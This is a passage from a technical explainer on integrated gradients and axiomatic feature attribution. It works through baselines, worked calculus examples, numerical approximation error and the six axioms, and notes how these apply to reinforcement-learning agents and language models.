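# Integrated gradients and axiomatic input attribution: what the axioms guarantee and where they fail for sequential decisions

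## What input attribution asks of a model

Input attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among its inputs. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina, an attribution gives every pixel a positive or negative share of the grade, and a doctor can then check whether the large shares fall on the lesions. Integrated gradients is one of the best-known attribution methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on a retinal network of this sort, as well as on models for text, translation and chemistry. They defended it with axioms, which are general properties they thought any attribution method should have. The formula is older and comes from economics, where it splits the cost of a shared project among its users.

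These methods were developed for models that make one prediction at a time. Researchers also apply them to models that make a long series of decisions, such as game-playing agents and language models, where the scores are harder to interpret.

### Features, gradients and baselines

A model here is a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number $F(x)$. Each $x_i$ is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel or a loan applicant's income. In text models, the raw inputs are the coordinates of the vectors that represent words. Nobody wants a score for a single coordinate, so analysts usually report one score per word. They therefore partly decide what counts as a single feature.

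Most networks return many numbers. An image classifier, for example, returns one score for each class, and someone has to choose which score to explain before attribution can start. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, note that choosing the winning class shows which parts of the input led to the prediction, while choosing another class shows whether the input held evidence for or against that class.

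The gradient of $F$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial F / \partial x_i$. Each measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients are easy to compute because the software that trains neural networks already has to compute gradients. They are also local, meaning that a gradient describes $F$ right around $x$ and may be a poor guide a short distance away.

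An attribution is a list of scores $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output. In Sundararajan and colleagues' definition, the list depends on both the input $x$ and a second input $x'$, called the baseline.

Attributing a model's output to its input features requires a second input, called the baseline, because a pixel's contribution can only be measured relative to some alternative. Sundararajan and colleagues appeal to how people assign blame, which is by imagining the situation without the supposed cause. Every feature in a network's input must take some value, so the analyst can't simply remove one and instead supplies a baseline $x'$ meant to represent absent information. For object recognition, they use an all-black image. The attributions then divide up the difference $F(x) - F(x')$, which equals the whole output only if the model returns zero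 at the baseline.

### The case where everyone agrees

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, have a small example that is worth working through. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years, $C$, from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, so $C$ is 115,000. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its change from the baseline, $a_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$. Besides the paper's baseline, the table includes a second one, an earlier plan with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 500 in the second.

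| | First investment | Second investment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 | |
| Contribution, baseline (0, 0) | 105,000 | 10,000 | 115,000 |
| Contribution, baseline (100,000, 500) | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

(The paper prints the 10,000 as 1,000, which cannot be right given its total.)

The gradient is much larger for the second investment, which is therefore the right place to put a spare dollar. With a baseline of no investment, the first investment accounts for most of the money, but with the earlier plan as the baseline it accounts for none, because it has not changed. All three rows are correct answers to different questions, and the two rows of contributions differ only in the baseline.

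Once the baseline is fixed, the methods give the same result in this example. Occlusion resets one feature to its baseline value and records the drop in the output, which for the first investment is 115,000 − 10,000 = 105,000. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 105,000. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, and it gives the same figure because the gradient here is constant along that line. The Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. It is also 105,000, because the order doesn't change the contribution here. Ancona and colleagues state the general result that all these methods return exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline.

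In a nonlinear model, the gradient varies with the input, and the effect of changing one feature can depend on the values of the others. Methods therefore give different scores for the same prediction if they take gradients at different points, or if they remove a feature while different sets of other features are present.

### Why Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms

The disagreement is considerable in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the features in the same order.

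Existing tests for comparing attribution methods can mislead. One test randomly alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls, on the assumption that a good attribution should produce a large fall. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images may look like nothing in the training data, and the output could fall for that reason alone. Another test uses photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object, and measures how much of the attribution lands inside the box. But the surroundings can also be evidence for the model's prediction. In Sundararajan and colleagues' picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which would be correct if the network had learned to associate butterflies with leaves.

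*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a network trained to sort questions by the type of answer required. Integrated gradients picked out sensible phrases such as "how many" for numeric questions, but it also picked out the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The paper explains this as an undesirable correlation the network had learned. That is quite plausible, but a faulty attribution method could have highlighted the same word. The researchers reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method, and the side effects of unnatural inputs.

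Later quantitative tests did not remove the difficulty. Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with occlusion on an image of a handwritten zero, deleting pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following occlusion's ranking lowered the network's score more at first, but after about 20 deletions, following integrated gradients' ranking had lowered it more. They concluded that occlusion is better for single pixels and integrated gradients is better for the joint effect of many. They argued that judging by eye is even worse, because people favour explanations that match what they already expected.

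Sundararajan and colleagues changed the kind of evidence used to judge attribution methods. They listed properties that a method should have whatever the network or the data, such as giving the same scores to two networks that compute the same function, and then proved which methods have them. Such a proof requires no test images and no trust in the model. They claimed that this approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method, leaving only those of the data and the network. That seems a little generous, because a method can satisfy every axiom on a list and still measure something other than what its user wants to know. People also have to argue about whether an axiom is desirable in the first place.

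### Models that decide step by step

A sequential decision model acts, observes the result and acts again. The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error by interacting with an environment. OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens an introductory course on the subject, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a partial one. The agent usually has only the observation, though textbooks often write as if it acted on the state. This matters for attribution because a feature that the agent never receives cannot get a score. A robot in a maze may see the same door from many places that each require a different move.

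An action is what the agent does at one step. The policy, written $\pi$, is the function from what the agent observes to its action, or to a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. At each step the environment also returns a reward, a single number, and the return is the total reward from a given step onward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

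$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts for 0.86 today, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts at all. The Q-value, written $Q_\pi(s, a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

A policy over a fixed set of actions has the same form as a classifier, since it takes an observation and returns one score per action. Attribution methods therefore run on it without modification. The analyst still has to choose which number to attribute, and the options differ more in meaning than they do for images. The probability of turning left measures how disposed the agent is to turn left, while the Q-value of turning left is a forecast of reward. In a hopeless position, all actions can have low Q-values even though the policy assigns one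 of them a probability near 1. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by their target of explanation, which can be a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the policy as a whole.

Memory makes it harder to say what a policy's inputs are. When one observation doesn't contain enough information to act on, a simple remedy is to give the policy the last few observations together. A more powerful one is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from step to step that summarizes everything so far. At step 50, the network receives the current observation and the hidden state from step 49. An analyst can treat that hidden state as another input or trace it back through the 49 earlier observations, and the two methods produce different lists of scores.

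Language models fit the same scheme. They generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the action as the next token, which is added to the end of the old state to form the new one. The reward comes only when the response is complete. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of possible tokens at 32,000 to 128,000. When the model chooses the fifth token of a reply, four of its input features are tokens it produced itself.

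When a language model works as an agent with tools, the unit of action may be larger. *Agent Lightning* (2025) treats everything the model writes in one call as a single action. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal and an observation, writes out its reasoning, and then produces the action that runs in the environment. The analyst again decides whether to count that reasoning as output or input.

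Throughout this report, "baseline" means the reference input $x'$. In reinforcement learning the word usually has an unrelated meaning, a number that a training algorithm subtracts from the reward to make its estimates less noisy. Han and Hu's title uses it in that sense.

### Credit, change and mechanism

Readers often conclude more from an attribution than it establishes. A small function shows how the possible interpretations differ. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

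Attribution methods address how to divide credit for that rise fairly between the features. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature half.

The credit a feature receives can differ from how much the output would change if that feature changed. Setting $x_1$ to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, a loss of 1, which is twice the credit that $x_1$ received. The same holds for $x_2$. The two losses add up to 2, but there was only 1 to share, so no division of credit could have matched them both. The credit and the loss were equal in the investment example, and experience with linear models is probably one reason people expect them to match everywhere. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute quantities relative to a chosen reference, and that reading those quantities as the effects of an outside intervention takes further assumptions about how the data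 arose, which papers rarely state. For an agent, a changed observation can also change the action, which then changes what the agent observes next.

What computation does the network perform inside? One network might multiply the two inputs directly. Another might square their sum, square their difference, subtract and divide by four:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\right]$$

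The two networks agree on every input, so integrated gradients gives them identical scores by design, and nobody could tell from the scores which network they had. Telling them apart is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what the parts of a network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also uses the term "attribution", but for scores that measure how much an internal component matters. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) extends gradient-based attribution to hidden units to find out what they do, on the grounds that scores for inputs give limited insight into the stages in between. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged a similar limit in 2017, writing that their work had not addressed the interactions between input features or the logic that the network employs.

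## How integrated gradients is computed

Because gradients are local, integrated gradients (IG) takes them at many points between the baseline and the input and combines them into one score per feature. The procedure is the same for every model:

1. Choose one output of the model, $F$, such as the score of the winning class.
2. Choose a baseline $x'$ to compare the input $x$ with.
3. Move from $x'$ to $x$ in small equal steps along a straight line, changing all the features together.
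4. Compute the gradient of $F$ at each intermediate input.
5. For each feature, average its partial derivatives over all the steps.
6. Multiply that average by the change in the feature, $x_i - x'_i$.

If the baseline is a black image, the intermediate inputs are dimmed copies of the original image. In a text model, they are weighted averages of the baseline vector and a word's vector, and may not match the vector of any actual word.

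In the exact method the steps are infinitely small, and the average becomes an integral. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the intermediate input at that point. Since $\alpha$ covers an interval of length 1, the integral is just the average partial derivative, or slope, along the line. (Other paths between the same two endpoints give other attribution methods.)

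### Two examples by hand

Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one feature to show why the gradient at the input is not enough:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. So $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only one feature could be responsible. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is the gradient times the input. Researchers call such a function saturated.

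For IG, the intermediate input is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives a score of 1.

With two features, the slopes can change along the way because the other feature is changing too. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 12. The intermediate input is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$, which gives

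$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 2(2\alpha)(3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2\int_0^1 12\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 8$$

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 (2\alpha)^2\, d\alpha = 3\int_0^1 4\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 4$$

The scores sum to 12. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input would give 24 and 12, which sum to 36, three times the correct total.

The exponents determine the two-to-one split, regardless of the sizes of the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for a product of powers measured from the baseline, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, the first feature gets 100/101 of the credit. They consider this fair because $x_1$ enters the multiplication a hundred times and $x_2$ once.

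### Why the scores add up

Completeness is the requirement that the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. For IG it follows from ordinary calculus. Write the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone:

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)$$

Then $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. As $\alpha$ grows, every feature moves at a constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so by the chain rule

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

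By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$. Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one IG score per feature. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, applied to a straight line. The theorem holds for any smooth path, so completeness is not evidence that the straight line is the right one.

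### Where the integral is undefined

The derivation requires the derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the line, so a single kink doesn't affect the result. In the saturated example, the slope is undefined at $x = 1$, but one point adds nothing to an integral.

IG can be undefined when the path runs along a kink in $F$. Sundararajan and colleagues require $F$ to be continuous and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, which in two dimensions means a set with no area. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ meets that condition because its kink is the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that diagonal, where, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out, the partial derivatives don't exist, so IG is undefined for that path. They therefore place the condition on the path itself.

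Software still returns scores, because programs usually take the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. Writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives slopes of 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ all along the diagonal, so $x_2$ receives all the credit. Writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1$ gives all the credit to $x_1$. Two implementations of the same function therefore receive opposite attributions, even though both sets of scores sum to 1, as they should. Exact ties along a whole path can occur when a network takes the maximum over neighbouring patches of uniform sky, with a uniform black baseline.

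One could round off the corner by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. Both slopes on the diagonal are then 1/2, however sharp the curve, so each feature gets half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the scores converge to those of the original ReLU network as softplus gets sharper, provided the path meets kinks only at a negligible set of points. The diagonal violates this condition, so the equal split is still a convention, though a more sensible one.

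### Replacing the integral with a sum

The integral rarely has a usable formula, so programs approximate it with a Riemann sum of $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each step requires one gradient computation. The formula evaluates the gradient at the right-hand end of each step, and the saturated example shows how much this choice can affect the attributions.

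| Steps | Where the slope is taken | Slopes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, right endpoints | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| Four, midpoints | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Five, midpoints | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |

Four midpoints give the exact answer because the kink happens to fall on the boundary between two steps. With five midpoints, one lands on the kink, where the software sets the slope to 0 by convention, and the error comes back.

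In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommended checking that the scores roughly add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and taking more steps if they don't. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) gives 200 to 1,000 as the typical range.

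For smooth models, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, as Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) note in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured the same rate for a variant of the method, where the error roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. In the $x_1^2 x_2$ example, ten right-endpoint steps give 9.24 and 4.62 instead of the exact 8 and 4, and a hundred steps give 8.12 and 4.06.

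Choosing the points differently can give far more accurate results for some functions. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, sets both the points and their weights, and with $m$ points it integrates any polynomial up to degree $2m - 1$ exactly. The slopes in this example are polynomials of degree 2 in $\alpha$, so two gradient computations give exactly 8 and 4. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a network for graph data entirely out of polynomials so that the rule would be exact. A network with $L$ of their blocks needs $2^{L-1}$ points. The rule is not guaranteed to be exact for ReLU networks, which are not polynomials.

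The number of steps an ordinary network needs varies widely, so a count that worked for someone else's model is not much of a guide. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports one experiment with a black baseline in which the scores summed to within 1% of the change in output after only eight steps. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, tested Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. With 16 steps the sum was off by 71% on average, and even with 128 it was off by 6.6%, which fails the 5% test.

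Swain and Singhi also asked where the steps should go. They derived an approximate upper bound on the error:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|h'(\alpha_k)\right|\,(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)^2$$

Here $h$ is the integrand, and the $\alpha_k$ are the points where the program evaluates it. Steps should be short where the gradient changes quickly. For Inception-v3 with a black baseline, this happens about a tenth of the way from the baseline to the photograph, where the dimmed photograph becomes bright enough for the network to respond to it. Good positions were worked out once, from 200 images, and reused for the rest.

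| Relative error of the sum | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Optimised positions | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

Better placement helps when the budget is tight, and makes almost no difference at 128 steps.

### Right total, wrong scores

Checking the sum can miss large errors, because errors in different features' scores can cancel. For example, suppose $F(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, where $f$ is the saturated function, with input (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0). The exact scores are 1 and −1, but five right-endpoint steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Both scores are wrong by 20%, yet their sum is 0, which is correct. More generally, Swain and Singhi note that the error in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error in the scores.

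*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how much this matters in practice. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant until some ReLU switches on or off. The paper's algorithm finds every switching point on the line from baseline to input, then computes IG exactly by summing the gradients of the segments, each weighted by the segment's length. The saturated example has two segments of length 1, with slopes 1 and 0.

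Sotoudeh and Thakur used this on three networks trained to classify small colour photographs. At the step count where the sum check passed, the mean error in the scores was about 25%, 24% and 45%, well above the 5% that people might assume from the 2017 advice. Getting the scores within 5% took an average of 137, 150 and 269 steps with left endpoints. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the left-endpoint and right-endpoint sums, needed 92, 92 and 223, leaving out images that needed over 1,000. They recommend it as the default, although it did worse on some images. Sometimes one step count gave an accurate result and the next one up or down did not, so they counted a result as accurate only if it stayed accurate when they added up to five more samples.

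The exact method took an average of 14,065 gradients per image on the largest of these networks. It also requires a piecewise-linear network, which rules out the attention and normalization layers of today's language models.

Some evidence from language models suggests that a stable ranking is no more reliable a sign of accurate attributions than a correct sum. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attributed a measure of a model's uncertainty to the words of a question. They used Expected Gradients, a relative of IG that picks baselines and points on the path at random. In four test cases with a baseline of all-zero vectors, changing the number of samples barely changed the ranking of the words, with a median correlation of 0.98. But the sum of the scores missed the required total by a median of 0.64, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. With a different baseline, made from a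 matching question, switching to ordinary IG with densely spaced points reduced the largest gap between the sum and the required total to about 0.00001. Four cases is very few, but the remedy takes little computation. Achara and colleagues advise checking the sum and repeating the calculation with more points to see whether the individual values change.

Using more points does not fix a bad path, because even an exact integral covers the whole path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in language models, IG from a zero baseline assigns nearly all the attribution to the earliest words. The paper traces this to the part of the path where the blended vectors are unlike real text.

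### Flat stretches of the path

IG collects gradients from the part of the path where the output is still changing, which seemed to solve the saturation problem. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether that part dominates the scores. For one photograph of a harvester, the output of Inception-v3 rose almost entirely in the first third of the path and then stayed level. The gradient shrank on the level part but remained well above zero.

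They split the path at the point where the output first reaches 90% of its total rise, and computed IG separately on each side. By completeness, the scores from the later part sum to only 10% of the change in output. Yet when measured by the root of the sum of squares and averaged over 2,500 photographs, those scores were about 2.5 times as large as the scores from the earlier part. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19, two other standard classifiers. The later part is also often longer. In Inception-v3, the split came 28% of the way along the path.

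Large scores with a small sum must mostly cancel. For example, $F(x_1, x_2) = 10(x_1 - x_2)$ is 0 everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but IG gives scores of 10 and −10.

The scores in this example clearly aren't noise. The model is linear, the first feature pushes the output up, the second pushes it down by the same amount, and the standard methods would all report 10 and −10. In photographs, though, Miglani and colleagues have some evidence that much of the contribution from the later part of the path is noise. The maps from that part looked speckled and had little in common with the maps from the earlier part. Using the earlier part alone also did better on a pixel-deletion test, scoring 0.284 against 0.249 for full IG on Inception-v3, and its attribution scores changed less when the researchers perturbed the image slightly. The gains are modest, and the deletion test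 is open to the usual objection that it creates unnatural images. Either way, their advice to plot the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total seems sound.

The choice of output also matters here. Miglani and colleagues attributed the logit, the raw class score before softmax turns scores into probabilities. Attributing the probability $p$ instead multiplies the logit's gradient by $p(1-p)$ and adds terms from the other classes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, which shrinks the contribution from the flat part of the path, but it is 0.25 if the probability levels off at one half.

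Later methods mostly try to remove the flat stretch. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates on the region where the output changes, after finding that for one image, a single gradient taken 2% of the way along the path gave an excellent explanation. *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path built from gradients. *IDGI* (2023) addresses the cancelling directly by discarding the contribution from the part of each step that leaves the output unchanged, which it treats as a source of noise. On $10(x_1 - x_2)$, this would discard everything and give both features 0, which is hard to defend for a linear model. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses the same principle to attribute a language model's prediction to its layers, crediting each step with the observed change in output. The scores then add up exactly for any number of steps, so checking the sum no longer tests anything.

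Kamalov and colleagues instead give less weight to gradients near the baseline. In the simplest version of their method, they multiply each gradient by $\alpha$. They proved that this reduces the variance caused by random gradient noise to a third of its original value, and confirmed it on three small functions with artificial noise. But in the networks that Miglani and colleagues studied, most of the change in output happens near the baseline. On the saturated example, the weighting reduces the score from 1 to 0.25. It also breaks ordinary completeness, because the scores now sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the path.

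## What each axiom requires and what it leaves open

The weighting that Kamalov and colleagues proposed reduces noise but gives up completeness. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the user needs completeness, and the same is true of the other axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues state six axioms, each a condition that a method must meet for every model, input and baseline. IG satisfies all six.

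| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. |
| Completeness | The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of 0. |
| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. |
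| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |

### Sensitivity (a) and completeness

Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a) on the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the previous section, because they give its only feature a score of 0 at the input 2. Sundararajan and colleagues note that fitting a simple model to the network's outputs near the input may not fix this. If all the sampled points lie on the flat part of the function, the fitted slope is also 0.

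Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail for a different reason. Both send a signal backwards from the output to the inputs and block it at a ReLU if it is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues tried them on this network:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal reaching $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is never positive, so both methods give $x_2$ a score of 0 for every input.

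The axiom requires only that the score not be zero when a single feature changed and the output changed with it. Few people would dispute that, but it is a weak requirement. A score of 0.001 would satisfy it, and so would a negative score for a feature that raised the output. The axiom also rarely applies, because it covers only inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, and a typical photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel.

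Completeness is stronger. If only one feature differs from the baseline, its score must equal the whole change in output, so it can't be 0. This argument also requires unchanged features to score 0. Otherwise, a method could always assign the whole change to the first feature on the list and still be complete. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) includes this step in its proof under the name "missingness". IG meets the requirement because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 for an unchanged feature.

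When several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them gets a nonzero score, as Sarpong and Commey point out. A feature that matters can still score 0. Take

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 2. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Yet resetting $x_2$ to 0 would cut the output from 2 to 1. The slope in $x_2$ climbs steadily from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and its average is 0. With (1, 0) as the baseline, only $x_2$ would differ, sensitivity (a) would apply, and IG would give $x_2$ a score of 1.

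Completeness is most useful when someone uses the model's output as a number, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums. In their chemistry example, a network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. Pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs accounted for −3%. Percentages like these only make sense if the scores sum to a known total. Multiplying the gradient by the input breaks completeness on most nonlinear functions, and so does occlusion. For example, occlusion's scores for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) sum to 2, but the output is 1.

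Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn seem to claim too much when they write that it grounds the meaning of each score's size and sign. Adding 1,000 to one atom's score and subtracting 1,000 from another's would leave the attribution complete. The 46% also does not imply that the prediction would fall by 46% if the model lost its information about bonded pairs.

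### Irrelevant features, combined models and symmetry

Sensitivity (b) requires a score of zero for any feature that the model doesn't use. An auditor checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode, for example, couldn't rely on a method that might give the postcode a large score even when the model's output doesn't depend on it.

Sarpong and Commey note that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give credit to a feature with no effect under certain rules for dividing credit. LRP starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's credit among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. Consider a linear network that computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and then outputs $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $x_1$. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. One LRP rule disregards negative contributions, so all the credit goes to $h_1$, which passes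 half of it to $x_2$.

The auditor still can't conclude from a score of 0 that the model ignores a feature. In the function $x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, IG gave $x_2$ a score of 0 although the output depends on it. Even if the model ignores an applicant's ethnicity, its decisions may correlate closely with ethnicity, because postcodes and incomes do. Exact independence is also uncommon in trained networks, where most weights are small rather than zero. The axiom doesn't limit the score of a feature with a tiny effect.

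Linearity is convenient when combining models. If a forecast is the average of ten networks' outputs, its attribution is the average of their ten attributions, provided they all use the same baseline. Doubling an output doubles its scores. Many gradient maps break linearity because they display the absolute value of each slope. The functions $x$ and $-x$ both have an absolute slope of 1, so under linearity their sum should score 2, but their sum is 0 everywhere and its slope is 0.

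The linearity axiom makes IG linear in the model, but not necessarily in the features. For $x_1x_2$, doubling both inputs from (1, 1) to (2, 2) quadruples each score from 1/2 to 2. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) lists a separate "linearity assumption" behind the use of heat maps on text, that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. A method can satisfy the linearity axiom on a model for which that assumption is badly wrong. The axiom also covers only weighted sums of outputs, so rescaling the scores for a logit doesn't give the scores for the corresponding probability.

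Symmetry preservation stops a method from favouring a feature because of its position in the list. In the model $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the features play the same role and should get the same score. A method that moves the features from baseline to input one at a time would break this axiom. For $x_1x_2$, with the same input and baseline, moving $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, and moving $x_2$ then takes it to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. According to Sarpong and Commey, Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that uses gradients to choose its path, also breaks the axiom.

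Few real models have inputs that are exactly interchangeable. Swapping two pixels in a photograph usually changes a classifier's output slightly, and then the symmetry axiom doesn't apply. It also doesn't constrain the attributions for $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 3), because the two input values differ even though the function is symmetric.

Equal scores can be a clue that a network treats features interchangeably. In a second chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although their neighbours were different. They examined the architecture and found that it had a flaw, which made the network treat all atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each kind of bond. The scores alone could not have established this, because IG can give equal scores to features that are not interchangeable. For example, it gives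 both features of $x_1 + x_2^2$ a score of 1 at (1, 1).

### Two networks, one function

To show that some methods break implementation invariance, Sundararajan and colleagues compared the network $f$ above with a second network, $g$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

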